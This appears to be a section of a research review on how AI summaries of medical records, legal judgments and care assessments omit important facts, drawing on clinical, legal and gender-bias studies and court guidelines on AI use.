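Definitions of an omission also differ. The emergency reviewers counted a fact as omitted only if they thought it belonged in the summary. Before discussing their differences, they agreed on 91.9% of judgements about omissions, compared with 95.8% for inaccuracies. The researchers attribute the lower figure to personal preference about what a summary needs.

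The most common problem was missing physical examination findings, in 20% of GPT-4's summaries, followed by gaps in the history of the current illness, in 10%. The 64 omissions included 13 abnormal examination findings, eight scans or X-rays, seven symptoms and seven details of treatment in the department. Two summaries left out the patient's allergies.

The hallucination rate is probably higher than a hospital would see. In 15 cases, the model filled a gap left by the software that removed identifying details from the notes. Many of the other hallucinations were follow-up instructions that the doctor had not written down but often suited the patient. Excluding these two kinds of error raised the share of error-free summaries from 33% to 47%. Omissions don't have a similar explanation, so they may outnumber hallucinations by a wider margin in ordinary use.

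### What doctors found missing from hospital tools

Several companies now build summarisers into hospitals' patient-record software. Kahl and colleagues collected feedback on Epic Systems' summariser, which selects a patient's earlier notes and summarises them for a doctor about to see the patient. Before UC San Diego Health launched the tool, ten physicians tried it on recent patients' records and wrote comments on 147 summaries.

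The researchers sorted the physicians' comments by theme. Missing information came up 46 times and hallucinations five times, while 71 comments were positive. The physicians commented on whatever they noticed, and nobody asked them to search for every gap, so these counts are not error rates. Missing facts are also harder to notice than false ones, so omissions may outnumber hallucinations by more than the counts suggest.

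The vendor required a positive or negative rating for each summary, and some physicians gave a positive rating but criticised the summary in their comments. A hospital that monitored only the ratings would have missed those criticisms.

The tool used one fixed prompt for everyone, which was part of the trouble. Six of the physicians worked in emergency medicine and four in primary care, and the two groups need different facts. One physician complained that a summary of a patient's history before a colonoscopy listed bunions and chicken pox.

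#### The Dutch discharge letters

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated another Epic tool, which used GPT-4o to summarize patients' stays at a university hospital in the Netherlands. The hospital had switched the tool on only for the study, and nobody edited its output. Clinicians compared 292 AI summaries with physicians' letters for the same patients, without knowing which was which.

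Twenty of the AI summaries (6.8%) scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. This table lists the kinds of content they lacked, and one summary could lack several.

| Missing content | Summaries, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Course of the illness in hospital | 10 |
| Management plan | 9 |
| Additional tests | 7 |
| Diagnosis or working diagnosis | 5 |
| Treatment | 5 |
| Medication | 5 |
| Medical history | 4 |
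| Follow-up or discharge advice | 2 |
| Physical examination | 1 |
| Laboratory results | 1 |

Most of these are central to a discharge letter, and half of the 20 summaries left out part of what the tool was built to summarize. The 6.8% includes only the worst cases, and a summary that scored 4 out of 5 could still lack a fact that its reader needed.

One possible reason some AI summaries were incomplete is that the tool wrote about the same amount for every patient, while a physician could write several pages about a complicated one. Physicians' letters averaged 204 words and ranged from 40 to 966. The AI summaries averaged 124 words and ranged only from 68 to 176. Mehri and colleagues did not report whether the 20 incomplete summaries came from the more complicated stays, which would have tested this explanation.

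#### A pilot on a working ward

There is less evidence from live use. Doctors on a Stanford University (2026) pilot ward received a new AI draft each day and could edit or ignore it. They reported less burnout, although the time they saved was modest compared with how much easier the work felt. According to *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Healthcare Purchasing News), the doctors reported some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations, and generally rated the summaries as low risk.

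Some doctors outside such studies are less confident. In February 2026, senior doctors warned that a pilot at Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, could lose clinically relevant information (*AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn*, 2026).

### Information that never reached the summariser

A fact can be missing from a summary because the model never received it. A longer summary would not help in that case, so researchers who compare only the finished texts can mistake a problem with the input for an effect of brevity.

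In the clearest example, *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, Ganzinger, Kunz and colleagues (2025) used the open model Llama 3 to write parts of the discharge letters for 25 patients who had undergone pancreatic surgery in Heidelberg. The model's accounts of treatment and recovery averaged 886 characters, compared with 2,047 for the physicians'. Its medical histories were slightly longer than the physicians', at 698 characters compared with 652.

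The model's treatment accounts may have been shorter than the physicians' largely because it had less information, rather than because it compressed too much. The model worked from a structured set of data fields, while the physicians had the whole record and their own memory of the patient. When the researchers checked ten of the physicians' letters, only 54% of the text had a counterpart in the data. If the same share applied to the treatment accounts alone, missing input would explain about 940 of the 1,160 characters by which the model's accounts fell short.

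The model also left out facts that it did have:

- It never mentioned height and weight, although the data included them only for patients whose body mass index was abnormal.
- It mentioned previous illnesses in fewer than half of the cases.
- It left out smoking and drinking habits in about three-quarters of the summaries, even when the data included them.
- It included the findings from tissue samples in only a third.

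Ganzinger and colleagues saw no consistent pattern in what the model kept. They also tried asking the model for about 2,000 characters, close to the physicians' average length for treatment, but saw no improvement on their test case.

The tool in San Diego could handle only 8,192 tokens in total, including the summary. Of the physicians' comments, 27 concerned this and other technical restrictions. In one case, the tool could read only two of the patient's notes. It ran on a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, and current models accept far more text.

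Larger limits have not solved the problem of selecting notes. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) evaluated an Epic tool in a system of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the tool's 706 summaries drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another and many concern routine care, so this doesn't mean that 94% of the relevant facts were missing. But a fact in an unselected note could reach the summary only if a selected note also contained it.

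The same evaluation compared 385 pairs of summaries, each pair produced by the tool from the same record. The two summaries had the same meaning in only 38% of the pairs. Two doctors who open the same patient's record could therefore read different facts, although the comparison doesn't show how often the difference mattered.

### What clinicians leave out

An AI summary with omissions may be better than the summary a patient would otherwise have, because clinicians write under pressure and their summaries also have gaps.

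The comparison with the most equal conditions for AI and doctors comes from primary care. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven doctors wrote 70 simulated records, each covering ten consultations. GPT-4 and a doctor who had not written the record then received the same instruction to summarize it in about 100 words for a clinician about to see the patient. Three other doctors, who could see the full record, rated each pair of summaries.

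The raters judged that GPT-4 was less likely than the doctors to omit important information, but they still gave the doctors' summaries a slightly higher overall score, 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00. One likely reason is that GPT-4 included more superfluous information. Raters agreed that a summary was free of it in 92% of their ratings of doctors' summaries, but in only 41% of their ratings of GPT-4's.

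The raters also guessed correctly 90% of the time whether a doctor or GPT-4 had written a summary, so their opinions of AI could have influenced the scores. All seven doctors were co-authors of the paper.

#### Two favourable hospital studies

In *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries*, Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison using real stays at five London hospitals. According to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, twelve doctors who regularly write discharge summaries assessed summaries of 1,294 stays without knowing who had written them. About half were the clinicians' originals and the rest were unedited drafts by GPT-4o mini. The doctors would have signed 92% of the AI drafts with minor changes at most, compared with 70% of the originals.

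*AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (2026), by the physician Yusuf Yesil, reports ratings of potential harm from missing or incorrect information. Of the AI's clinical summaries, 26.2% scored 3 or more, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians'. For the plan after discharge, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%. The ratings combine omissions with errors, so they don't show how much of the AI's advantage came from including more.

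The AI drafts and the originals described different patients, which matters less in a sample of this size than in a small one. The stays were also short, with a median of three days, and the researchers generated the drafts long after the patients had gone home.

The London team had reached this result after considerable adjustment. In an earlier study, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) began with a prompt whose summaries doctors refused to sign in 20 of 43 cases. After the team revised the prompt and removed less useful notes from the input, doctors refused 7 of 39. The form may explain part of the drop, since it offered "yes, with minor changes" only in the second round. On nine cases held back for testing, doctors judged eight clinical summaries and seven plans complete, but would have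 signed only three of the nine discharge summaries unchanged.

Researchers at Stony Brook University studied summaries of longer hospital stays, where there is more to leave out. Spangler (2026), in *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better*, reports that physicians compared GPT-5.2's summaries with doctors' summaries for 60 cases. They preferred the AI summaries 95% of the time and found fewer clinically relevant omissions in them. Their ratings of potential harm did not differ significantly between the two.

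#### Why the comparisons disagree

Other comparisons have favoured the clinicians. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers 100 hospital stays of three to six days in San Francisco. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) covers notes written when a patient moves from the emergency department to another team. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, describes a Korean experiment in which six emergency physicians worked on 50 cases with and without AI drafts. The table lists these with the studies above.

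| Study | Result for missing content | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| Shemtob and colleagues, primary care | AI less likely to omit important information | AI |
| Goldsmith and colleagues, London | Harm score of 3 or more for missing or wrong content: AI 26%, clinicians 45% | AI |
| Stony Brook study, long stays | AI had fewer clinically relevant omissions | AI |
| Korean study, emergency notes | Completeness out of 5: AI drafts 4.34, physicians 4.03 | AI |
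| Mehri and colleagues, Dutch hospital | Median completeness out of 5: AI 4.5, physicians 5.0 | Physicians |
| Handoff notes | Completeness out of 5: AI 4.00, physicians 4.16 | Physicians |
| San Francisco hospital stays | AI more concise but less comprehensive | Physicians |

Newer models do not fully explain the split in results. The London drafts came from GPT-4o mini, a smaller model than the GPT-4o used at the Dutch hospital. The London team designed its prompt with the doctors who write such summaries, while the Dutch hospital used the vendor's standard prompt for every department.

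The raters also had different information. In London and in the primary-care study, they could check each summary against the record, but the Dutch raters saw only the two letters. They could notice a missing fact only if the other letter included it or the account didn't make sense without it. This favours the longer letter, and the physicians' letters were 65% longer on average. Mehri and colleagues point out that family doctors also read discharge letters without the full record. Rating letters this way is a reasonable test of how they read, but it can't measure how much of the record is missing.

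Clinicians' letters also arrive late or not at all. Of the 1,065 patients discharged from the Dutch hospital during the study week, only 300 had a finalised physician's letter. Williams and colleagues cite research in which patients without a summary had a 79% higher rate of readmission within seven days. This is only an association, and wards that fail to send letters may have other problems. None of the comparisons in the table count missing letters as omissions.

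### Whether a doctor's review catches omissions

Hospitals usually treat AI summaries as drafts that a doctor must check. This check catches omissions only if the doctor notices that something is missing.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the most direct test of how well doctors check AI drafts, a randomised trial in a children's emergency department. The researchers randomised 153 children, and doctors prepared their discharge documents from either the usual templates or an AI draft. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of which had AI drafts, and doctors edited 48 of those drafts before signing. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the record did not support, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

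Yesil gives no figure for omissions, so it is unclear how many the doctors caught in the trial. The wrongly expanded abbreviations suggest that doctors miss errors that look plausible. Omissions may be even harder to catch, because a wrong expansion is visible on the page. However, the earlier planted-error experiment found little difference between the two.

CARE's small clinician study provides the better evidence on omissions. Without flags, the clinicians found only about half of the omissions, even though their task was to look for them. A doctor signing letters at the end of a shift would probably find fewer.

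Editing can also remove content. In the Korean experiment, AI drafts that physicians had edited scored 4.23 for completeness, slightly below the raw drafts at 4.34 but above the notes physicians wrote by hand. The physicians may have cut details they thought unnecessary, so the edited notes were not necessarily worse. The median time to write a note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32 seconds, which leaves little time to search a record for missing facts.

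To be sure that a summary omits nothing important, a doctor has to read the full record, which would use up most of the time the summary saves. Doctors in the primary-care study needed a median of seven minutes to read a record of just ten consultations, while GPT-4 summarised one in 16 seconds.

Review should also work better when the reviewer knows the patient. The doctor who signs a discharge letter has usually treated the patient and may remember an allergic reaction that the draft leaves out. The San Diego tool served doctors who read a summary before meeting a new patient. They have no such memory, so an omission is harder for them to notice. None of these studies compared the two groups.

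To make checking faster, the hospital system NYU Langone now links every fact in its AI summaries to the note it came from, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. These links help readers quickly confirm what a summary says, but not find what it leaves out. A list of important statements missing from the summary, like those CARE or OmitEHR produces, would address omissions more directly.

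### From a missing fact to a decision

Three of the documented omissions show how a gap in a summary could affect a patient's care. The studies do not report that any of the possible clinical consequences described here happened.

One of GPT-4's emergency summaries left out that staff had activated a "code stroke", the alert that brings a specialist team to a patient with a suspected stroke. The patient later went home. Knowing about the alert might lead a family doctor to check what the team had ruled out and arrange prompt follow-up, since a brief loss of blood flow to the brain can precede a full stroke. If the doctor read only the summary, they might treat the same symptoms as a minor complaint.

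In Heidelberg, doctors adjusted a patient's blood-pressure medicine and later stopped it because the patient did not tolerate it. The AI summary mentioned the adjustment but not that the drug was stopped, so a family doctor could prescribe it again. A separate section of the letter lists the patient's medicines, and the doctor might notice that the drug was missing. But the list would not explain why, and the doctor might take its absence for a mistake.

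A San Diego physician noticed that an AI summary of a patient's notes left out an ongoing kidney transplant assessment, which one of the notes mentioned. The omission could affect a decision about a blood transfusion, because a transfusion can make it harder to find a compatible donor. A doctor who knew about the assessment would have a reason to consult the transplant team before giving a transfusion that could wait.

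The stopped drug is the real case most like the anticoagulant example, because the summary includes an event but omits the later one that reversed it.

#### Potential harm and observed harm

Most of the clinical evidence on harm consists of doctors' estimates. Williams and colleagues had one senior emergency physician score every error in GPT-4's summaries from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). The average was 0.57, below 1, the score for distress or inconvenience. The physician rated omissions as potentially slightly more harmful on average (0.67) than hallucinations (0.42).

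A few errors were more serious than the average suggests. Only three scored 4 or more, which means at least a potential for permanent harm, and two of those were omissions. One left out the stroke alert, and the other left out an eye pressure measurement, which can reveal a condition that causes blindness if untreated. Two such omissions in 100 summaries would be a high rate for a hospital with tens of thousands of visits a year. But a rate based on two cases is very uncertain, and the scores are based on the harm possible if nobody finds the missing fact elsewhere.

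To observe harm, researchers would have to follow patients and find out whether someone acted on an incomplete summary and what happened next. Few have done anything close to this. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed risks to patient safety.

The children's emergency trial did follow families, but it measured how well they understood the discharge information, not their long-term health. It found almost no difference between the two groups. Reviewers judged that none of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy with serious consequences, though with a sample of that size, the true rate of such discrepancies could still be as high as about 2.5%.

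None of the results described here links an injury to an omission in an AI summary. This is limited reassurance, because the researchers mainly measured ratings, understanding and workload. Their results would not include a patient who received the wrong drug from a different doctor weeks later.

### Whether brevity or training is the cause

None of these clinical studies isolates the effect of a summary's length on omissions, because in each comparison between a shorter and a longer summary, the two had different authors.

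Shorter summaries did not always have more omissions. GPT-4's emergency summaries had a median of 235 words, compared with 370 for GPT-3.5's, but 47% of GPT-4's had at least one omission, compared with 50% of GPT-3.5's. The better model seems to have used its space more efficiently. The Stony Brook researchers also describe their AI summaries as more concise than the doctors' versions, and reviewers found fewer relevant omissions in them.

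The Dutch and San Francisco discharge studies found the opposite pattern, with AI summaries that were more concise but less complete. Compression to a harmful degree would produce this pattern, but so would a model that received less information than the physicians had or prioritized different details.

The primary-care study comes closest to controlling for length, because the AI and the doctors both had to write about 100 words. The AI's lower rate of omissions therefore did not come from a more generous limit, though its summaries may still have run longer than the doctors'. The study also can't show what either would have added with 200 words.

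The effect of training is even harder to judge because the hospital researchers used finished models and did not vary the reward used to train them. The Dutch team could not choose the model or publish the vendor's exact prompt, which told the model to prioritise relevant events and leave out routine details. The narrow range of lengths at that hospital could come from this prompt, from preference training, or from both.

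Jhaveri and colleagues varied the reward for a clinical summariser, but none of their rewards included a length term. They tested its notes on recorded consultations, not with patients whose care depended on the notes.

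## Legal evidence: judgments, case files and official records

In a legal text, a few words can determine who wins or what someone must do next. A court's holding is the point of law that settles the case and later courts may have to follow. The short passages around it often determine whether it applies to a particular reader. The examples below are invented and concern a rent dispute.

| Kind of passage | Example | What a reader may get wrong without it |
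|---|---|---|
| Exception | "except for leases signed before 2020" | Whether the rule covers them |
| Condition | "provided that she pays it into court" | What they must do to benefit from the rule |
| Deadline | "within 21 days" | Whether they can still act |
| Procedural history | "on appeal from a temporary order" | Whether the dispute is over |
| Dissent | "one of the three judges would have ruled for the landlord" | How likely a higher court is to disagree |
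| Limit of the holding | "we do not decide whether this applies to shops" | How far the ruling extends |

Suppose a court rules: "A tenant may withhold rent while the heating is broken, provided that she pays it into court." A ten-word summary could stop at "broken" and omit the seven-word condition. A tenant who relied on that summary would keep the money, and her landlord might then be able to evict her for not paying. Under the full ruling, she has to pay the rent into court.

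Every word of that summary comes from the judgment. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output where errors have serious consequences, notes that a summary made only of statements from its source can still reverse the source's meaning.

### How much of a judgment AI summaries cover

*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) reports the most detailed measurements, from tests on summaries of 1,049 Canadian legal opinions. Annotators had already marked each sentence that stated an issue (the legal question), a reason for the decision or a conclusion. These sentences made up under 8% of the opinions but about two-thirds of the human-written summaries.

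Eight open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters summarised each opinion. The prompt specified the same number of words as the human summary, but not which content was important. The opinions averaged 4,382 words and the human summaries 273, a compression ratio of about 16.

GPT-4o split each salient argument into atomic facts, and an AI judge decided whether the summary supported, omitted or misstated each one. The score for a summary *S* is

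$$\text{ARC}(S) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{1}{|F_r|}\sum_{f\in F_r}\delta(f,S)$$

where *R* is the set of salient arguments, *F*<sub>r</sub> is the set of facts in argument *r*, and δ is 1 if the summary correctly covers the fact and 0 otherwise.

The rent ruling shows how such an average can stay high when a summary omits a crucial condition. Suppose the judgment has one issue and one reason, each with a single fact, and a conclusion that the software splits into the permission and its condition. A summary that omits only the condition scores 1, 1 and 0.5 on the three arguments, for an average of 0.83. The best model in the experiment averaged 0.73 across all the opinions, so this summary would score higher even though the tenant could lose her home because of the omission.

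#### Omissions and misstatements

Every model omitted far more facts than it misstated. The table shows the range across the eight models, as a share of all salient facts.

| Opinions and AI judge | Missing | Misstated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 opinions, GPT-4o | 36–56% | 2–5% |
| The same 100 opinions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 31–49% | 3–6% |
| All 1,049 opinions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 28–47% | 3–6% |

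Changing the judge moved a model's share of missing facts by three to seven points. The boundary between omissions and factual errors is also uncertain. In one of the paper's examples, from a scientific article, GPT-4o classed a dropped comparison as a factual error because the remaining sentence was misleading. GPT-4o might classify the rent summary the same way, so some omissions probably appear in the "misstated" column.

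The models had room for most of what they omitted. The human summaries covered 98% of the salient arguments' content, and the models had the same word target. The figure is high partly because the salient arguments are the ones in the human summaries, but it shows that the content fits. The models must therefore have omitted most of it because they included other content or used more words for the same content, unless they wrote well below the target.

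Elaraby and Litman found that the models drew mostly on the beginning and end of an opinion, while the human summaries followed no fixed pattern. The models also covered conclusions better than issues or reasons, even when the researchers compared arguments of similar length and position. A reader of such a summary is more likely to learn who won than why, and the reasons often determine whether the ruling applies to different facts.

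Telling the models what to look for did not reliably help. When the researchers asked four of the models to emphasise the key arguments in summaries of the same length, two Qwen models improved slightly on the legal opinions and the others did not. "Key arguments" is a vague instruction, and a prompt that asked for every condition and deadline might do better.

All eight models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so their omission rates are weak evidence of how today's leading models perform. The experiment also used one target length per opinion, so it can't show which arguments the models would drop first under a tighter limit.

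#### Gaps in the human summaries

The human summaries also have gaps, so the test has the same gaps. One of the opinions, from Regina in 1987, concerned a warrant to search a house for weapons. The police had relied on an unidentified informant, and the warrant's challengers argued that nothing established the informant's reliability. The judge upheld the warrant. The judge could decide only whether there was any evidence on which the justice of the peace who issued it could reasonably have been satisfied, and could not substitute a fresh opinion.

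The human summary mentions the informant, the "reasonable grounds" test and the result, but leaves out this limit on the judge's role, so a reader could easily conclude that the judge had weighed the evidence afresh and found it convincing.

Legal experts do not always agree on coverage either. Two of them had rated 90 summaries of legal opinions on a four-point scale, with a weighted kappa of 0.46. Elaraby and Litman removed three summaries on which the experts differed by more than one point, which raised agreement to 0.61, and compared the remaining ratings with automatic scores. Their own score, which checks each fact, correlated with the experts' average at 0.59 when GPT-4o was the judge and 0.64 with the DeepSeek model. Simple word overlap reached 0.54, so checking each fact predicted the experts' ratings only modestly better, but its main advantage is that it identifies which facts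 are missing.

### How other studies grade legal summaries

In several other studies, people read the judgment and the summary together, but only some of the grading schemes could catch a dropped condition. Raters in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) read ten court decisions, five criminal and five from private law, with nine summaries of each. They score coverage of the key facts from 1 to 7, where 6 means "nearly all key facts". The rent summary could earn a 6 because it omits only one key fact.

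The same raters also judge whether a summary favours one side, such as the defence. This is useful in law, where the parties want different facts to stand out. A summary for a landlord's lawyer might properly begin with the condition. A summary that left it out would support the tenant's argument but mislead the tenant.

In *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026), a law expert reads an Indian judgment with four AI summaries, two in English and two in Hindi. The expert rates how well each summary preserves important information and gives separate ratings for its coverage of the facts, the reasoning and the final ruling. These separate ratings would reveal a summary that gave the ruling without the reasoning. But the rent condition is part of the ruling, so a summary that omitted it could still get a fairly high rating for the ruling if it covered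 the rest.

Two schemes evaluate summaries field by field. In *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (2025), legal researchers and students check each main field in structured summaries of 50 judgments and record missing content (false negatives) separately from wrong content (false positives). *Nyay-Darpan* (2025), which covers Indian consumer disputes, scores omissions from the case overview under "oversimplification", but its single yes-or-no question about evidence covers both hallucinations and omissions. A lawyer who saw a "no" would have reason to distrust the summary but would not know whether to look for something false or something missing.

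Separate fields for conditions and deadlines would make such gaps easier to see, because an empty field is easier to notice than a clause missing from a paragraph. They would also help with very long texts. One of the judgments used to test the AQgR system runs to 108,263 words, and a 273-word summary would have a compression ratio of nearly 400.

### Care records and entitlement

Official records can affect a person's rights even if they never reach a court. In England, local councils arrange long-term care for adults according to need, and staff form their first impression of that need from written records. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether AI summaries describe the same needs differently for men and women.

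Rickman started with real descriptions of 617 older people, which social workers at a London council had written for needs assessments between 2010 and 2020. Each description was 200 to 500 words long. Rickman used Llama 3 to produce a second version of each text with only the person's gender changed, and discarded pairs whose sentences did not match in length. Rickman also excluded texts about domestic violence or sex-specific medical history, because changing the gender would have changed the situation.

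Four models then summarised both versions: Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and two older models, BART and T5. Each summarised them with caps of 50, 75, 100, 150 and 300 tokens and with no cap, which gave 29,616 summaries. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences by gender. Gemma's showed the most, and the table gives some of its word counts.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
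|---|---|---|
| Physical-health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental-health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects a tendency to open women's summaries with phrases such as "The text describes", while men's summaries more often began with the person. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". In another, the summaries described an 84-year-old man as having "no care package and poor mobility" and the woman as "independent and able to maintain her personal care".

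Gemma's gap came mostly from facts omitted for women, not facts invented for men. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms that were absent from the original text and found only 18 cases across all four models. The models' outputs vary at random, so any single pair of summaries could differ by chance. The totals are better evidence, and about 400 synthetic records produced a similar pattern.

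#### From wording to a decision

Wording matters because the legal test for care depends on what a person can do. Under England's 2015 eligibility regulations, an adult qualifies if an impairment or illness leaves them unable to achieve at least two of a list of everyday outcomes, and this significantly affects their wellbeing. Someone who can manage only with help counts as unable. Gemma's "requires assistance" for a woman and "unable" for a man may therefore be legally equivalent. But one summary described the woman as "able to manage her daily activities", while the man's described him as "unable to access the community". A care manager could read hers as evidence that she does not qualify.

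The lack of a care package matters in the 84-year-old's summary because it means nobody is yet meeting the person's needs, which affects how soon the council should act. Rickman argues that such differences could affect how quickly people receive care and how much they receive. An in-person visit should correct some first impressions, but Rickman thinks it optimistic to expect it to correct all of them. The study measured wording and did not track decisions about care.

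It also includes one of the few tests of whether a length limit makes unequal treatment worse. The limit did not significantly change the gap in sentiment (how positive or negative the summaries sounded) between men and women. Tight limits therefore do not seem to have caused Gemma's bias, although the test covered only tone, not whether the summaries left out particular conditions.

A model can treat women and men equally and still leave out important facts, because this test would not detect a serious illness missing from both versions. Llama 3 used 13,696 physical-health terms for women and 13,618 for men. Both counts were lower than Gemma's for women, though Llama 3's summaries may have been shorter.

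Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the findings apply to councils. Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* reports that it is unclear which models councils use. Google responded that Gemma was by then in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*. A newer version may not have the bias, but a council would have to repeat the comparison to find out.

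### What courts allow

Courts have begun to set rules for their own use of AI. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published the second edition of its guidelines on 20 October 2026. The first edition, from 2024, focused on raising awareness of risks. Eleven courts told *Canadian Lawyer* in a survey that the 2024 principles shape their judges' approach to generative AI. Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* that the new edition encourages judges to use AI within limits and lists examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses.

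Under the guidelines, an individual judge will not usually have to disclose the use of an AI tool, just as judges do not disclose help from a law clerk. Courts must be open about which tools they use and for what kinds of work. A party might therefore know that a court has a summarising tool without knowing whether the judge used it on their submissions. If a summary left out their best argument, they would have little reason to suspect the summary.

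Quebec's courts are more restrictive. Their joint guidelines of September 2026 are recommendations, aimed especially at courts that lack a secure, authorised tool of their own (Cour supérieure du Québec, *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, 2026). The lawyer Kyla Lee explains in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?* (2026) that judges may use AI to revise or translate their own writing and to find information in a specified set of sources, but not to analyse facts, assess evidence or draft reasons.

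A summary of a case file is hard to classify as a permitted or forbidden use. It helps a judge locate information, but it also selects which facts the judge sees first, and that selection is close to analysis. Asking where a witness mentions the broken heating would leave more of the selection to the judge than asking for the witness's main points.

The UK judiciary's guidance of December 2023 treated summarising as one of the safer uses of AI. It accepted that AI could help with summaries but did not recommend it for legal research, as the law firm Torys' *Is AI judging me?* explains. The judiciary has since replaced that version, and Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* announces more detail on misinformation, bias and the quality of datasets. Distinguishing research from summarising makes sense as a defence against invented cases, which are a risk when a model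 answers from memory. It does less to prevent omissions, because a model can leave out a condition even when it has been given the full judgment.

### Why invented cases come to light first

The court failures described in *Flow-by-Flow* involve fabricated citations. In the best known, *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer filed a brief citing cases that a chatbot had invented. In another dispute, a lawyer unknowingly cited non-existent cases, and the trial court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later set aside.

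Fabricated citations are easier to expose than omissions. An opposing lawyer can search for a cited case and show the judge that it does not exist. To discover that a summary had left out the condition in the rent ruling, someone would have to know that the tenant's adviser had relied on the summary, obtain it and compare it with the judgment. Otherwise, the adviser might appear to have misread the law, and the court would have no reason to mention AI. Published decisions are therefore probably a poor guide to how often omissions cause legal errors.

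Medicine has better evidence because researchers have examined summaries and notes from working systems. Fox and colleagues, for example, draw on 565 real notes by three AI tools in clinical use, and an independent panel verified an omission in 87 of them. The legal studies described here used summaries generated for research, so they do not show how often lawyers, judges or care staff receive a summary with a serious gap.
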